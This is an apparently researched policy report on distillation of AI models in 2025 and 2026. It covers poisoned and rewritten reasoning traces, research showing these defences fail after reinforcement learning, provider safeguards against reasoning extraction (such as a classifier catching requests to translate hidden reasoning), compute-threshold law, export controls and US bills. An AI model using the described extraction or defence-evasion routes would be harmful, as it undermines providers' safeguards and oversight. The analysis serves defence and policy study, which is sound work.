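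Calculating a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Fortunately Δ(*v*) is also the rate at which log *p*(*v*) changes as the stand-in's parameters move in the direction that raises its loss. A small step *ε* in that direction gives an estimate:

$$\Delta(v) \approx \frac{\log p_{\theta + \epsilon \nabla \ell}(v \mid c) - \log p_\theta(v \mid c)}{\epsilon}$$

The provider can therefore prepare one slightly damaged copy of the stand-in beforehand. At each token, it runs the damaged and undamaged copies and favours tokens to which the damaged copy assigns a higher probability than the undamaged one does. This adds two runs of a small model to each run of the teacher.

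As a hypothetical example with *τ* = 1, suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and *λ*Δ is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. The weights become 0.9 and 0.74, so the teacher writes the second token 45% of the time instead of 10%. If both tokens lead to valid arguments, no reader would notice the change. But a third token with a probability of only 1 in 10,000 and a *λ*Δ of 9 would get a weight of 0.81, nearly as much as the first.

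Zico Kolter, one of the method's inventors, showed samples containing tokens of that third kind in a talk on antidistillation sampling. Most of the text was reasonable, but fragments of computer code appeared in a problem about middle-school students and money. At the setting he discussed, the teacher still answered 80% of questions correctly, and the accuracy of a student trained on its traces fell from 62% to about 45%. Kolter expected that a copier could get around the method with some effort, for example by filtering the traces.

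The paper compares poisoned traces with traces from ordinary sampling at settings where the teacher is equally accurate, and the poisoned ones produce much worse students. This is a fair test of the idea, but a provider would also want to know how much accuracy the teacher loses compared with its normal, unaltered performance. In later tests by another group, low, mild and high levels of poisoning lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. Even at the lowest level, a teacher that normally gets 80% right would get 72%, and few customers would pay for that.

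### Rewriting a finished trace

Rewriting avoids the loss of accuracy because the changes begin after the teacher has finished its answer. Ma and colleagues used a language model to edit the finished trace, aiming to make it teach a student less while keeping it coherent and leading to the same answer. Plain instructions to the editing model worked well in their tests. They also used rewriting to plant a watermark, a pattern that a student picks up in training and that the provider can later look for in the student's outputs. A watermark wouldn't prevent copying, but it could link a finished model to its teacher, which is evidence that accusers in 2026 mostly lacked.

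Other methods from 2026 alter less of the text. One changes a trace only around the sentences on which the rest of it depends most. Its designers treat the changes as a limited number of deletions, so they can calculate how easily a copier could detect the tampering. In their experiments, students performed worse while the traces stayed coherent. Hartman and colleagues found that a student and its teacher rank the sentences of a trace similarly even before distillation, which suggests why the method might work on students that the provider has never seen.

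The coherence of an altered trace matters to the provider because customers complain about strange text and a copier can filter it out. But even a coherent altered trace is a poor substitute for the raw one when a customer is trying to find a mistake.

The evidence that small changes work is mixed. When researchers compared nine defences on a Qwen3-14B teacher and a Qwen2.5-7B student, paraphrasing the teacher's text barely affected the student. Poisoned examples mainly made its conversation less fluent. Only removing the chain of thought seriously harmed its mathematics, lowering its MATH500 score from 67.8% to 31.4%, but this did not affect its programming. Zhang and colleagues measured 71.2% for the same student before any training. Test settings vary, but the student may well have gained nothing in mathematics even from the undefended traces.

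### When the copier continues with reinforcement learning

Most tests of these defences stop once the student has finished training on the teacher's text. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that a serious copier would then train the student further with reinforcement learning, so a defence has to leave the student worse off even after both stages.

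They first checked that a copier would have a reason to continue. In their mathematics experiments, students trained by reinforcement learning beat distilled students in almost every case, and students that received both kinds of training did best. This seems to contradict DeepSeek's result at 32 billion parameters, where the distilled student did much better. The difference is probably due to the teachers, since DeepSeek's student learned from a far larger model, while most of the students here learned from a 14B model that had itself been trained by reinforcement learning on the same kind of questions.

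Distillation helps the later stage by making rare successes less rare. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per question needs at least one success to learn from. If each attempt has a *p* = 0.1% chance of success, a group of 16 contains a success only 1.6% of the time. This rises to 56% at *p* = 5% and 81% at *p* = 10%. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation raised pass@*k* for large *k* more than reinforcement learning did, while reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy more.

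Judging by these numbers, a defence can weaken a student at first and still fail. Suppose clean traces would raise a student's success rate on some problem from 0.1% to 10%, and poisoned traces would raise it only to 5%. Straight after distillation, the defence has halved the student's success rate. But at either rate, the student succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further, and the gap can close.

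Javaheri and colleagues observed this with antidistillation sampling, using a 1.5B teacher and a 0.5B student from the Qwen family. After distillation, the students trained on poisoned traces performed worse than the one trained on clean traces. After reinforcement learning, the students with low and mild poisoning had almost caught up with the clean-trace student, and they beat a student that had received reinforcement learning without distillation. Only the highest level of poisoning did lasting harm, but at that level the teacher had lost 86% of its accuracy, so the student was learning from a very bad teacher.

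Javaheri and colleagues then tested summaries, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers. A weak open model, with no special training, wrote substitute traces from the summaries and answers that customers normally receive. A small student model was trained on these traces, and after reinforcement learning it improved about as much as it would have with full traces. The researchers conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough for someone to reconstruct an approximate trace. They reported the results to the three providers, who agreed to publication.

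This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that exact traces keep an advantage after some reinforcement learning, but the experiments differed in several ways. OpenAI used only a small amount of reinforcement learning and compared exact traces with high-level summaries, apparently without reconstructing anything. It also tested coding and security work, where one attempt can take many steps and a lot of computing. Javaheri and colleagues tested mathematics problems that a program can check immediately. They applied reinforcement learning after distillation only to models of up to 3 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger ones.

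Anthropic's nine-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is similarly uncertain. Javaheri and colleagues say that an earlier Anthropic evaluation measured students immediately after distillation. If the SWE-bench evaluation did too, further training might shrink the gap. Current evidence suggests that summaries protect mathematical reasoning poorly against a copier who can use reinforcement learning, but nobody has shown the same for long software tasks.

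Not every copier can afford reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's 32B experiment involved more than five million attempts, which is beyond the means of most hobbyists and many university groups. The companies that American providers accused of copying in 2026 routinely train models this way. A defence that works only against people who skip this stage would stop small copiers but make copying only somewhat more expensive for large ones.

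Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences working on batches of responses could do better than those that treat each response separately, because the same output can serve two purposes. A mathematician may ask for a proof for a research project, and a copier may ask for the same proof as training data. Removing steps from the proof harms both equally, and the provider cannot tell from a single request which of them sent it.

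A copier's requests look different from a mathematician's when many are viewed together, because few mathematicians need 100,000 proofs spread evenly across subjects. A provider can then act against the whole collection without altering the proofs it gives ordinary customers. But a copier can spread the requests over thousands of accounts, which makes it hard to tell which ones belong together.

### Anthropic's reduction of 90 to 99 percent

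In October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence that its defences had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the same result as a number of extracted reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

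Wallstreetcn describes three layers of defence. The first restricts what customers can do with encrypted reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Copiers had repeatedly tried to make the model reveal its traces through such edits. Older Claude models can't read the traces of newer ones. Only the organisation that made the original request can use a trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

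The second layer is a two-stage classifier that detects and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. For example, it caught people asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. The third layer is meant to discourage repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block. It charges only if the safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after their attacks began.

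Some legitimate developers have to update their software because it edits old messages. A few have harmless requests blocked and pay for them anyway. An agent may send 50 requests in one session, so if the error rate were at its limit of 0.1% and errors were independent, about 5% of such sessions would have at least one request wrongly blocked. The true rate is lower than the limit, and errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most developers may never have a request wrongly blocked, while a few have many.

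Anthropic also says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. It points out that companies have a financial incentive to do nothing, since defences cost money and distillers are paying customers. This makes the effort more credible, but the 90 to 99 percent figure still needs careful reading.

The figure counts only reasoning tokens extracted by distillers that Anthropic recognised. It omits copiers who escaped notice both before and after the change, and it overstates the reduction if some copiers switched to a new method that went undetected. It also excludes answers and summaries, which student models can also learn from. Copiers who give up on Claude may move to another closed model, as Anthropic warns when it urges other providers to build similar defences.

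A 99% reduction in data can reduce what the student learns by much less than 99%, so Anthropic's figure doesn't measure how much worse the copies became. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. If a campaign of that size shrank by 99%, about 1.5 million exchanges would remain, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used for its six students. Muennighoff and colleagues' student lost only about three points on AIME when they cut its training set by 98%, though the loss might be much larger with a less careful selection or a weaker base model.

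### OpenAI's fall from 54.0 to 0.2 percent

According to O'Shei, OpenAI's figure instead comes from an internal benchmark in which testers tried to make a model reveal protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation. They succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) that both numbers are averages over OpenAI's in-house tests.

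Some of OpenAI's safeguards resemble Anthropic's. If a customer or an agent edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the protected reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also scan the instructions a model sends to outside tools, in case it has copied its reasoning into them. OpenAI combines these measures with changes to how it trains the model, so the comparison between two models doesn't show which of them had the largest effect.

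A copier can try again after a failure, so the success rate determines how many attempts each trace takes. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, one trace would take about two attempts on average at 54.0% and 500 at 0.2%. At the lower rate, a thousand traces would take half a million attempts, and 800,000 would take 400 million. That much activity should be easy to detect, and it would be expensive even for a large company.

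But the success rate of the best attack would be a better measure of security than the average. If 499 kinds of attack always failed and one always worked, the average would also be 0.2%, yet a copier who found the one that worked would need only one attempt per trace. The benchmark also covers only attacks that OpenAI thought to include, and the people behind the campaign the company disrupted in September had a strong incentive to invent new ones.

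Anthropic's and OpenAI's results can't be ranked against each other because Anthropic estimated how much text real adversaries obtained, while OpenAI tested how often its own attacks succeeded. Both results concern the extraction of hidden traces, so neither covers a copier who works from ordinary answers and summaries, as Javaheri and colleagues did. A more direct test would have one developer train two student models, one on data available before the new defences and one on data available after, with the same amount of reinforcement learning, and compare both with the untuned model.

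All of these defences also depend on the provider running the model. They have no effect on R1 and other models that people have already downloaded, or on public sets of traces such as SYNTHETIC-1 and OpenThoughts.

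## 2025 to 2026: what governments can still control

Unlike providers, governments can regulate chips, companies and markets, and some have passed laws that apply to developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Clark argued in January 2025 that R1 had made controls on AI capabilities moot. A short calculation shows how far he was right about laws based on computing power.

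### The computing needed to make a copy

A standard estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

$$C = 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model trains on. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a developer fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples of 6,000 tokens and goes through the set twice, the total is

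$$C = 6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (800{,}000 \times 6{,}000 \times 2) \approx 1.8 \times 10^{21}$$

This estimate assumes that the developer updates every parameter, and it leaves out the computing needed to compare each token with earlier ones, which adds about 6% for traces of this length. A third pass through the set would raise the total to 2.8 × 10²¹. The EU also counts computing used to generate synthetic training data, but generating the traces with R1 adds less than 4 × 10²⁰, because only 37 billion of its parameters are active for each token.

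A chip like the ones DeepSeek used can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, the fine-tuning would take about 1,300 GPU hours, or about a week on eight chips, and would cost about $2,600 at $2 per GPU hour.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning by the same developer.

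The EU has a separate rule for people who modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, they count as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If they can't find out or estimate that amount, the Commission uses a third of the computing threshold for the original's category. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so the 32B version took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

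| Rule | Threshold in operations | Threshold divided by the fine-tuning above |
|---|---|---|
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 54,000 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| EU, modifying a systemic-risk model of unknown computing | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 |
| EU, modifying Qwen2.5-32B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 600 |

Training a copy takes far less computing than any of these thresholds. Muennighoff and colleagues' s1, for example, took seven GPU hours, or about 10¹⁹ operations. The EU's one-third rule also lets developers use more computing to modify a base model that took more computing to train, even though strong base models tend to need the fewest traces to become good reasoners.

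The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 directly covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if their computing cost exceeded $5 million, so that rule would not have applied to a $2,600 copy either. Later amendments brought the bill closer to California's law.

### What a threshold still catches

Fine-tuning a student model takes far less computing than training the teacher and the base model it depends on. A government could therefore regulate those two models and leave the fine-tuning alone. But the EU's computing threshold would not have covered either of them in DeepSeek's experiment.

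DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It then spent $294,000 on 147,000 GPU hours to turn V3-Base into R1. Those hours would add only about 5 × 10²³ operations even if every chip had run at its full 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Including Qwen2.5-32B and the fine-tuning, the total is about 7 × 10²⁴, still below the EU's threshold for a single model.

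Larger open-weight models do cross the threshold. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of business users, but officials must first notice the model, and by then people may already have downloaded it.

The computing thresholds may soon miss some of the best closed models as well. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that many took "considerably less" and adds that the figure includes reinforcement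 learning.

California requires developers to publish a report for each new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic already publishes such reports voluntarily, but another developer could release an equally capable model below the threshold and publish nothing. The EU's lower threshold probably covers more of these models, although Anthropic did not give a compute figure for each.

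*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan's data show that pretraining loss can be a poor guide to capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, as Radar Digital reports. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored lower, at 137 compared with 149.

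Fine-tuning on traces comes after pretraining, so a limit on pretraining loss would also fail to cover the reasoning ability a student model gains from it. Kaplan warned that such a limit might push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic instead proposes judging finished models by their capabilities, ability to evade monitoring and role in developing other AI systems, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Those tests would also work on a copy, if someone had the authority to run them.

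The LessWrong post called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. One commenter pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. The commenter guessed that matching one of these, Fable 5.0, would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest efficiency gains. Another commenter thought that secret projects would be easier than the designers of one such agreement had assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

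A run of 10²⁶ operations is still hard to hide. To finish one in three months at the speed assumed above, a developer would need about 32,000 chips. A run of 10²⁵ would need about 3,200. Governments can find clusters of that size and control the sale of the chips, but they can't realistically monitor everyone who rents eight chips for a week.

### Chip export controls

The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, according to Federal Reserve figures cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. A company that can't get enough chips can still fine-tune a student model, but it will have trouble training a larger base model, running long reinforcement learning or serving millions of customers. The best argument for using chip controls against copying is that they restrict the work that copied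 text can't replace.

In *Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler and Hayum also argue that controls limit how much copied text a company can train on. Estimates of the computation required give this claim little support for fine-tuning. Under Lambert's generous assumption, Alibaba's 151 million alleged exchanges with Claude amount to at most 3.8 trillion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters once on all of them would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, or about 240 chips running for three months. Reinforcement learning is different because the company must use its own chips to generate the model's attempts.

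The main argument against relying on export controls is that they make copying more attractive, as Lambert observed. The article in Just Security describes distillation as the latest way of adapting to the controls, after smuggling, front companies and renting computing power abroad. A senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Other Chinese developers have carried their training data to clusters in Southeast Asia.

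American policy has not been consistent either. In January 2026 the Trump administration eased its rules for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to commercial buyers in China. Officials used to refuse export licences by default, and now decide case by case. The Commerce Department could restore that default for particular companies by putting them on its Entity List, which requires a licence to sell them controlled goods. But listed companies have created new subsidiaries within weeks, and as part of a trade truce Washington suspended a rule on subsidiaries until November 2026.

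The Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. In 2026, both Anthropic and the US government accused the company of distilling American models. The listing restricted Zhipu's access to chips but apparently did not stop it from getting answers from Claude.

### Access to APIs and checks on customers

The Commerce Department does not treat answers from an API as goods under its export rules. Remler and Hayum explain that an Entity Listing therefore may not stop an American provider from answering a listed company's questions. They suggest that Congress could pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote use of controlled technology. They suggest that the president could also declare a national emergency and forbid American companies to serve particular customers.

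API access is a good place to intervene because every answer comes from the provider, which can stop answering at any time. The provider can also look at what customers ask, who they claim to be, where their requests come from and how their behaviour changes. Checking the identity of customers who buy millions of answers would not affect most other customers.

But many customers reach a model through another company. If someone uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share users' inputs or outputs with the model's developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter can send requests under their own credentials and split them among several hosts. The developer may then not know who the customer is or see all of their requests. Any duty to check customers would have to cover these intermediaries.

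Customer checks also do little against people who buy identities. One Chinese reseller, CloseAI, lists banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses, and the leading reseller of Claude access has made more than 50,000 sales. Small copiers could stay below any sensible volume limit by spreading their questions across accounts. Muennighoff and colleagues' 59,029 questions divided among 1,000 accounts would come to about 59 each.

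In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner warned that many ways of cracking down on distillation would also flag legitimate activity and obstruct ordinary business. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Customer checks seem most useful for very large purchases of agentic work, because a copier can't easily replace these with a thousand well-chosen traces.

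### Sharing data on attacks

Someone copying a GPT model can query it through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so each company sees only some of the requests. The companies are more likely to recognise the copying if they compare payment details, network addresses and patterns of requests.

American AI companies already exchange some of this information under a 2015 law on cyber threats. According to Toner, their lawyers advise them to limit these exchanges in case they break antitrust law. She wants the Justice Department to state clearly that the companies may cooperate on defence. Remler and Hayum want similar guidance on the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers can disclose about their customers. They also suggest a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts, so that companies can find matches without revealing the text. Technology companies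 already use such a database to identify terrorist material.

Hashes may work less well here than they do for terrorist videos, which often stay the same when people repost them. A language model can easily rephrase 100,000 questions, and changing one word changes an ordinary hash completely. Account and network data should be harder to disguise, although copiers can buy new accounts and addresses.

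Sharing information also lets competitors decide together whom to exclude. A start-up wrongly labelled as a copier could lose access to every leading model on the same day, without knowing which company had reported it. A right of appeal would reduce this danger, as would sharing only account and network data and not customers' prompts. With those limits, sharing probably has the fewest drawbacks of the measures, and a company can warn others about a network of false accounts without first proving what happened to the text.

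### Contracts, trade secrets and computer fraud

The simplest legal claim against a copier is breach of contract. Toner points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all found that the copiers had broken their terms of service. A provider could win without proving that its model's answers are secret or that it owns their copyright, but it would need a defendant who had agreed to the terms and whom a court could compel to pay. A reseller with forged documents is a poor defendant, and a company that only bought the reseller's records may never have agreed to the terms.

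It is less certain that trade-secret law applies. According to the article in Just Security, whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets is a novel question, since the provider sells them to customers. A prosecutor would also struggle to show that those outputs gave a competing model its abilities, according to 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site. Toner thinks recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could perhaps count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

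Computer-fraud law may suit these cases better, because it is easier to prove that someone used false accounts than to prove how they trained a model. But an American court can do little to someone who stays in China. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Lawsuits like this can disrupt individual resellers, but other resellers replace them.

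### American measures in 2026

On 22 April 2026 Toner testified in the Senate, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation. In a White House memorandum the next day, NSTM-4, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, he singled out China. Kratsios promised to share information with American companies and find ways to hold the foreign companies accountable.

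The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, in a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar. China's embassy in Washington had already denied such accusations and said Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property.

Toner's testimony was more cautious than the memorandum. She saw strong evidence that Chinese companies were copying American models, but thought it unlikely that copying was the main reason they kept up. She warned Congress that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for example by diverting investigators from Chinese cyberattacks. Hackers who steal a company's weights get the whole model, which distillation cannot reproduce exactly.

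She also argued that companies should not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks. An outside auditor could examine sensitive material on a company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, and the same arrangement would work for raw traces.

The joint advisory of September 2026 by the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The campaigns' scale and sophistication are good evidence that the companies valued the outputs, but they don't show how much the companies' models improved.

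The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But these models came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's release. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had released it under a licence that lets anyone use it.

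The agencies recommend that American companies detect suspicious behaviour, share intelligence and "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. Altering responses has a serious drawback, because a company that wrongly suspects a hospital or an engineering firm could give that customer worse answers without telling them. If the company blocked the request instead, the customer could at least complain. Tests of altered traces also suggest that a copier can undo much of the damage with reinforcement learning.

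Congress had several bills before it by late 2026. Remler and Hayum support the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging lawmakers to pass it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on the AI Cyber Defense Act. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two measures on the government's own use of Chinese models. The broadest measure is a Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

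| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | public list of copiers, formal decisions on Entity Listings, sanctions | passed in committee, April |
| Remote Access Security Act | export authority over cloud and API access | not yet law in June |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | official definition of distillation attacks, voluntary standards | announced in October |
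| China FIREWALL Act | ban on federal use of Chinese models and software built on them | introduced in October |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | ban on Defense Department use of listed Chinese models and their derivatives | proposal in October |
| Senate AI draft | duty of care, power to block unsafe models, override of state AI laws | draft in September |

As of mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. David Sacks suggested that companies' own defences might reduce the need for the government to intervene. The article in Just Security takes the opposite view, because a copier loses little more than some accounts to technical defences. It calls for Entity Listings first, then limited sanctions, then full blocking sanctions, with a clear way for a company to get them lifted.

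China could retaliate against sanctions by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has before. The United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths, so sanctions meant to protect AI companies could hurt manufacturers.

### European and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act has no rule specifically on distillation. It regulates models on the European market wherever their developers are based, and it treats reasoning traces from a licensed teacher model the same as traces obtained through false accounts. Open-weight models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so a European university can fine-tune models distilled from R1 without falling under the strictest rules. The Act can be applied without proving where a model's training data came from, but it gives an American provider no particular help against anyone who copies its model's reasoning.

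China's 2023 rules on public generative AI services require developers to use data and base models from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. Those rules could cover text obtained through fraudulent accounts, but Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique and rejected the American accusations. The United States can restrict access to its own chips and services, but it can't inspect a Chinese company's training data without China's cooperation.

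### Releasing weights and traces

A government could instead restrict what developers publish. The best reason to do so is that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. A short testing period before release could find dangerous abilities while only the developer controls the weights.

Withholding a model protects its abilities only until someone else releases an equal one. Chinese models have trailed the best American models by about seven months on average since 2023, according to the article in Just Security. If that gap persists and Chinese developers keep publishing weights, an American ban on open models would delay general access by months and leave users with Chinese models to download. Researchers who study monitoring would also lose some of the models they most need.

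The United States has mostly chosen to restrict its own purchases and encourage domestic alternatives. Zhou describes one of these, Beam, an open-weight model that the American startup Reflection AI released in October 2026. It has 501 billion parameters, with 23 billion active at a time. Nvidia, which has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, sells chips rather than access to a closed model, so it benefits when more people run their own models.

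Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill shows how hard it is to regulate copied models by ancestry. Its ban extends to models substantially derived from listed Chinese models through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 would probably be covered, because it started as one of Alibaba's Qwen models. An American model trained on another developer's traces might also be covered if those traces came from R1. The seller may not know where the traces came from, and an inspector with only the weights would struggle to prove it. A requirement to test the model for security problems would be easier to enforce than a requirement to know its whole history.

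### Lawful distillation and the power of large providers

Distillation is an ordinary part of AI development. Toner notes that Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academics regularly distill commercial models in their research. OpenAI sells customers tools for distillation. A law that treated every model trained on another model's outputs as stolen would cover much of the industry.

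Defining which copying to prohibit is harder. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes objections to the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Critics say its definition relies too much on terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time. They would limit it to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's capabilities. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each company on the government's list, and explicit protection for open-source work and safety research.

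This narrower definition would protect a researcher who broke a rule while using an honestly opened account. But it could miss a company that bought millions of Claude conversations from a reseller without opening a false account itself. Congress could also cover buyers who knew how the reseller had obtained the conversations, but their knowledge would be difficult to prove.

Enforcing the providers' terms could also entrench the largest companies, which generally accept distillation for research but not for building a competing model. If the government backs those terms with sanctions, an established company gains some control over who may compete with it. An American start-up that can't use Claude's outputs might turn to DeepSeek's, but then be unable to sell its product to the Pentagon. It would have to rely on American open-weight teachers or pay for more reinforcement learning of its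 own, which large companies can afford much more easily.

Supporters reply that companies will invest less in new models if others can copy them cheaply. Representative Pat Harrigan, who sponsored the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that a copier could follow six to twelve months behind for 5% to 10% of the cost. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a ban on all competing models. A rule against false identities and industrial-scale evasion would cover the conduct alleged in 2026 without restricting ordinary research.

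American developers are also in an awkward position to argue for strict rules, because writers, artists and media companies are suing them for training on their work without permission or payment. Those lawsuits don't excuse a copier who forges documents, but they make it harder for a provider to argue that training on someone else's text is in itself theft.

Governments can use sanctions to keep DeepSeek from buying chips and procurement rules to keep R1 off government computers, but neither measure affects the copies of R1 that people already have.

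### Preparing for models that anyone can run

Some researchers therefore put more weight on preparing for the spread of AI capabilities than on preventing it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the general argument that controlling which models exist becomes harder as more developers can build them, and that restrictions also block beneficial uses. It recommends measures that help society avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them and recover from the damage. For a cyberattack on a hospital, that could mean prosecuting people who sell attack tools, keeping the hospital's software up to date and maintaining backups that the attacker can't reach.

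Toner developed a related idea in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. When a leading company first builds a model with a dangerous ability, few others can do the same, but the ability spreads as costs fall. She calls the time before it spreads an adaptation buffer, and argues that governments should use it to strengthen defences instead of trying to keep the ability scarce forever.

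Access controls such as hidden traces, customer checks and chip controls are useful even if they delay copying by only a few months, because the delay gives defenders time. They are much less useful if nobody uses that time. Representative George Whitesides, the other sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, similarly described each month without copying as a month "to build the safeguards this technology needs".

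Governments would first need to know what each new model can do. One American proposal would have the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of advanced Chinese models within 72 hours of their release, and have the government's cybersecurity agency warn the public about particular dangers. For open-weight models, officials could download and run the weights without the developer's permission. They could also fine-tune the model before testing it, since an attacker might do the same. A test of the original weights could miss abilities that fine-tuning on a few hundred good traces would bring out.

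The best argument against relying on adaptation is that some defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a hospital may need years to replace a machine that runs on old software. A seven-month delay will not protect that hospital unless work on the replacement has started before the model appears.
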